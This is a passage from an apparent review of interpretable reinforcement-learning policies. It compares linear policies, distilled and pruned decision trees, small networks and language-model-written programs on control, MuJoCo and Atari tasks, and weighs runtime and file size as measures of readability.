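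|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,306 | 3,000 | 3,909 |
| Walker2d | 4,205 | 3,500 | 11,389 |
| Ant | 2,072 | 2,500 | 5,146 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,024 | 11,500 | 6,722 |

The best linear policy averaged a return of 11,600 on the Humanoid, which many researchers considered the hardest of the robots tested. This was the highest return reported up to then.

The half-cheetah is the exception, with a gap of about 6,500 points. Another linear policy reached 6,722, so the search accounts for at least 1,700 points of that gap. Nobody knows how much of the rest is due to the linear form and how much to the search. Luck also strongly affects what the search finds. Over 100 runs with different random seeds, the method succeeded in about 70% of runs on most robots but only 20% on Walker2d.

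These results show that a linear policy can earn a high return, but not that anyone understands the policy. Some runs produced humanoids that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. All of these policies are tables of weights of the same size, and a reader would find it very hard to tell from the weights which policy produces hopping and which produces walking. Recht later wrote, in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), that the benchmarks seem to be more about exploiting the simulator's approximations than learning reasonable ways to walk.

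A linear formula is even less informative when its inputs have no names. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) gives one for a Ms. Pac-Man agent that begins 7.37 + 0.000277·x₂ − 0.000194·x₄ and has six more terms. The formula is short and exact, but readers can't tell from it which variables, if any, represent ghosts or pellets.

### Forty thousand small policies

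Mazes and robots are selected cases. To see how readability and return go together more generally, Kohler and colleagues copied networks into about 40,000 small policies across 16 environments: eight classic control tasks, four MuJoCo robots and four Atari games with object lists as inputs. The teachers came from a public collection of trained networks. The students were of four kinds:

| Student | Sizes |
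|---|---|
| Linear policy | set by the numbers of inputs and actions |
| Decision tree | 4 to 128 nodes |
| Oblique tree | 4 to 128 nodes |
| Neural network | two hidden layers of 2 to 16 units |

Copying the teacher with DAgger gave better students than behaviour cloning did on the control tasks and the robots. On the Atari games, DAgger with VIPER's weights did best. The students almost always matched their teachers on the control tasks, but on average they did worse than their teachers on the robots and the games.

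To compare the readability of such different policies without human readers, Kohler and colleagues rewrote each one as plain Python, with every multiplication and test written out in sequence. The three-line Mountain Car policy is one of these programs. They then measured how long each program took to choose an action and its size in bytes, as proxies for the effort of following one decision and of reading the whole program, respectively.

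The rewriting was essential because, in their original form, policies of the same kind got nearly the same measurements regardless of their number of parameters. Software libraries handle small and large calculations in much the same way. After the rewriting, larger policies took more time and space. Trees were faster than networks, but networks could take up fewer bytes than trees with a similar number of parameters.

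Some relatively readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 state features, and the half-cheetah task, which has 17, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180. By both of the measurements Kohler and colleagues used, the best compromise between readability and return was a small network in Lunar Lander and a tree in Pong. In Lunar Lander, simpler policies did no worse, up to a point. Only fairly simple policies solved Pong, which Kohler and colleagues suggest could be because simplicity prevents overfitting.

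A policy can count as having "solved" a task here with a fairly low score. The threshold for the half-cheetah is a return of 3,000, about a third of what good networks achieve. Kohler and colleagues say they lowered some thresholds that seemed too strict, especially for the robot tasks.

The Seaquest result is also weak evidence about how much performance is lost by using a tree. Trees had at most 128 nodes and networks at most 16 units per layer, and all four Atari games together account for only about 400 of the 40,000 policies. Small networks failed at Seaquest too, so the failure isn't specific to trees. A larger tree, or a small one found by a better search, might still succeed.

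Kohler and colleagues then trained a random forest to predict running time and size from properties of the environment. The number of state features was the most useful predictor of both, with an importance of about 81 out of 100 for running time but only about 36 for size. Much of the running-time result probably arises because a linear policy or a network has to multiply every input by a weight, so more inputs mean more work even if the task is easy. The forest was also trained on only 16 environments.

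### What seconds and bytes leave out

Running time and file size measure how much there is to read, not whether a reader understands it. Replacing the name "ball_y" with "s[7]" throughout a program makes the file smaller but hides what the variable means. The Mountain Car rule of Dhebar and colleagues, which divides by the square of the position, would still do well on both measures. So would a Pong program that follows the wrong paddle, although a reader may spot that fault more easily in a short program.

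Running time probably understates how much easier an ordinary tree is for a person to follow than a set of weighted sums. A processor multiplies two long decimals about as easily as it compares them, while a person can compare 0.02 with 0 at a glance but needs paper to multiply −30.830 by 0.02.

Kohler and colleagues defend running time and file size as stand-ins for readability by pointing to agreement with earlier findings. Trees do better on running time, as they did in user studies of classifiers, and networks sometimes do better on file size, as Lipton said could happen. Since both outcomes were already in the literature, this check would have been hard to fail. More convincingly, they also found that networks that scored as more readable were much faster to verify. But this again compares networks with one another, and the speed at which a solver verifies a network doesn't show how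 well a person understands it.

### Pruning a tree one step at a time

An engineer who already has a large tree can cut it back and measure the cost at each step. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, a preprint still under revision, did this in ten tasks. They first copied trained networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves:

| Task | Network | Tree |
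|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Lunar Lander | 149 | 233 |
| Lunar Lander, continuous | 262 | 236 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

In six of the ten tasks, the tree came within 3% of its teacher or beat it. The table omits Acrobot and both versions of Mountain Car. These results cover only trees before pruning, and few people would read a tree with a thousand leaves.

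The teacher network that the tree outperformed in Lunar Lander was weak. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network had overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. Whatever the reason, a readable policy can outperform a network that is far from the best possible policy.

The newer half-cheetah tree kept only 56% of its teacher's return, while the tree of Bastani and colleagues kept 96%. The newer tree still scored about 1,000 points more, because its teacher was much better. Percentages of a teacher's return are therefore a poor way to compare trees from different studies. The best linear policy of Mania and colleagues scored even higher, 6,722, although on an older version of the task. A linear policy's weighted sums seem better suited to smooth running than a tree's thousand fixed responses.

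The pruning method that worked best in most tasks removes the parts of the tree that the agent rarely uses:

1. Run the policy and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree, and keep it if the return hasn't fallen too far.
4. If it has, put the nodes back, split the batch in half and try each half separately.

The third step is necessary because a rarely used branch may be the one that prevents a crash. In the continuous version of Lunar Lander, where a return of 200 counts as a solution, pruning produced these trees among others:

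| Leaves | Average return | Spread | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | ±95.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | ±125.5 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 | ±149.8 | 62.1% |
| 121 | 136.8 | ±157.8 | 51.9% |
| 32 | 206.4 | ±91.0 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 | ±157.2 | 63.9% |
| 29 | 185.3 | ±130.5 | 70.4% |

A tree with 32 leaves solves the task, but the pruned tree with 121 leaves is far from solving it. Adding tests with the same action on both sides would turn the 32-leaf tree into a 121-leaf tree that acts identically, so the best 121-leaf tree is at least as good as the 32-leaf one. The larger tree did poorly because the pruning method failed to find a better one, not because decision trees can't represent a good policy at that size.

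If the wide spread describes differences between episodes, an average over 100 episodes would still be uncertain by roughly 20 to 30 points either way. The 38-point drop from 32 leaves to 31 could be largely chance, though the 70-point difference between the trees with 121 and 32 leaves probably isn't. An engineer who picks the 32-leaf tree because it has the highest average among trees of similar size is also likely to pick one whose average was raised by chance. Kohler and colleagues guarded against this by rerunning each policy they selected for 100 new episodes.

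Pruning doesn't necessarily produce the smallest tree either. In cart-pole, the pruned tree had six leaves, while VIPER needed only two for a perfect score in a shorter version of the task. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that the number of leaves may not measure readability well, since a larger tree with clear features can be easier to understand than a smaller one. They leave tests with people to future work.

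### The largest tasks so far

Having many inputs is less of an obstacle for programs that can apply the same rule to many objects. Space Invaders has 188 state features in Kohler and colleagues' version, more than Seaquest, but Ahmed and colleagues obtained a Python program for the game that outscored a PPO network trained for 20 million steps. The program uses one rule for every approaching bullet, estimating how soon it will hit and moving out of the way. Their programs also outscored PPO in Asterix and Fishing Derby but scored lower in Pong, Breakout and Freeway.

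Recent work on Seaquest makes only part of the policy readable. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) argue that rules for single joystick moves become too numerous to read in complex games. Their system, NEXUS, uses readable rules to choose among skills, such as surfacing for oxygen or shooting enemies, and a separate neural network to carry out each skill. A language model helps write the rules and a reward for each skill.

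In the most readable version of NEXUS, exactly one rule applies in any situation, so a reader can see why the submarine in Seaquest is surfacing but not how it steers on the way up. In another version, several rules can apply at once and a network picks among the skills they allow, so the choice is partly opaque. Emunds and colleagues report returns competitive with ordinary deep reinforcement learning in Seaquest, Kangaroo and Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. They also found that ordinary agents mostly shot enemies in Seaquest, while NEXUS learned the other skills more evenly.

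Robots with many joints are still a problem for policies built from meaningful quantities. The half-cheetah controller of Ahmed and colleagues, which uses features written by a language model, ran 213 metres in 1,000 steps. But their Humanoid finished 0.44 metres behind its starting point, and their Hopper and Walker2d robots moved only 1.5 and 3.1 metres. These three robots earn points for every step in which they don't fall, so their returns overstate how well they walk. The linear policies of 2018 earned far more on the same kinds of robot, but they use weights on raw sensor readings, which are harder to understand.

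Results are more encouraging in scheduling, where the programs of Hu and colleagues came within about 1% of the best known schedules even with 100 jobs and 20 machines. Hu and colleagues also prove that deeper programs can represent stronger policies, but they limit programs to four levels to keep them readable, giving up some possible return.

In 16 single-player text games, the Python policies from *AutoHarness* did better than GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort in three, worse in five and equally well in eight. The policies cost almost nothing to run, while testing GPT-5.2 with and without reasoning cost about $640.

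All the Atari programs above receive a list of objects from another tool. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), a language model instead writes programs that work from screenshots and choose an action every 200 milliseconds. These programs have to find the objects themselves, so anyone who wants to understand the whole policy must read the image-processing code as well as the rules for acting.

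Games against a skilled opponent are a larger gap in the evidence, and *AutoHarness* left them out of its experiments with pure code. Mansour and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was unknown how much performance interpretable policies lose in Go, chess and Atari. The Atari results now put some limits on that loss, but none of the readable policies described here plays Go or chess.
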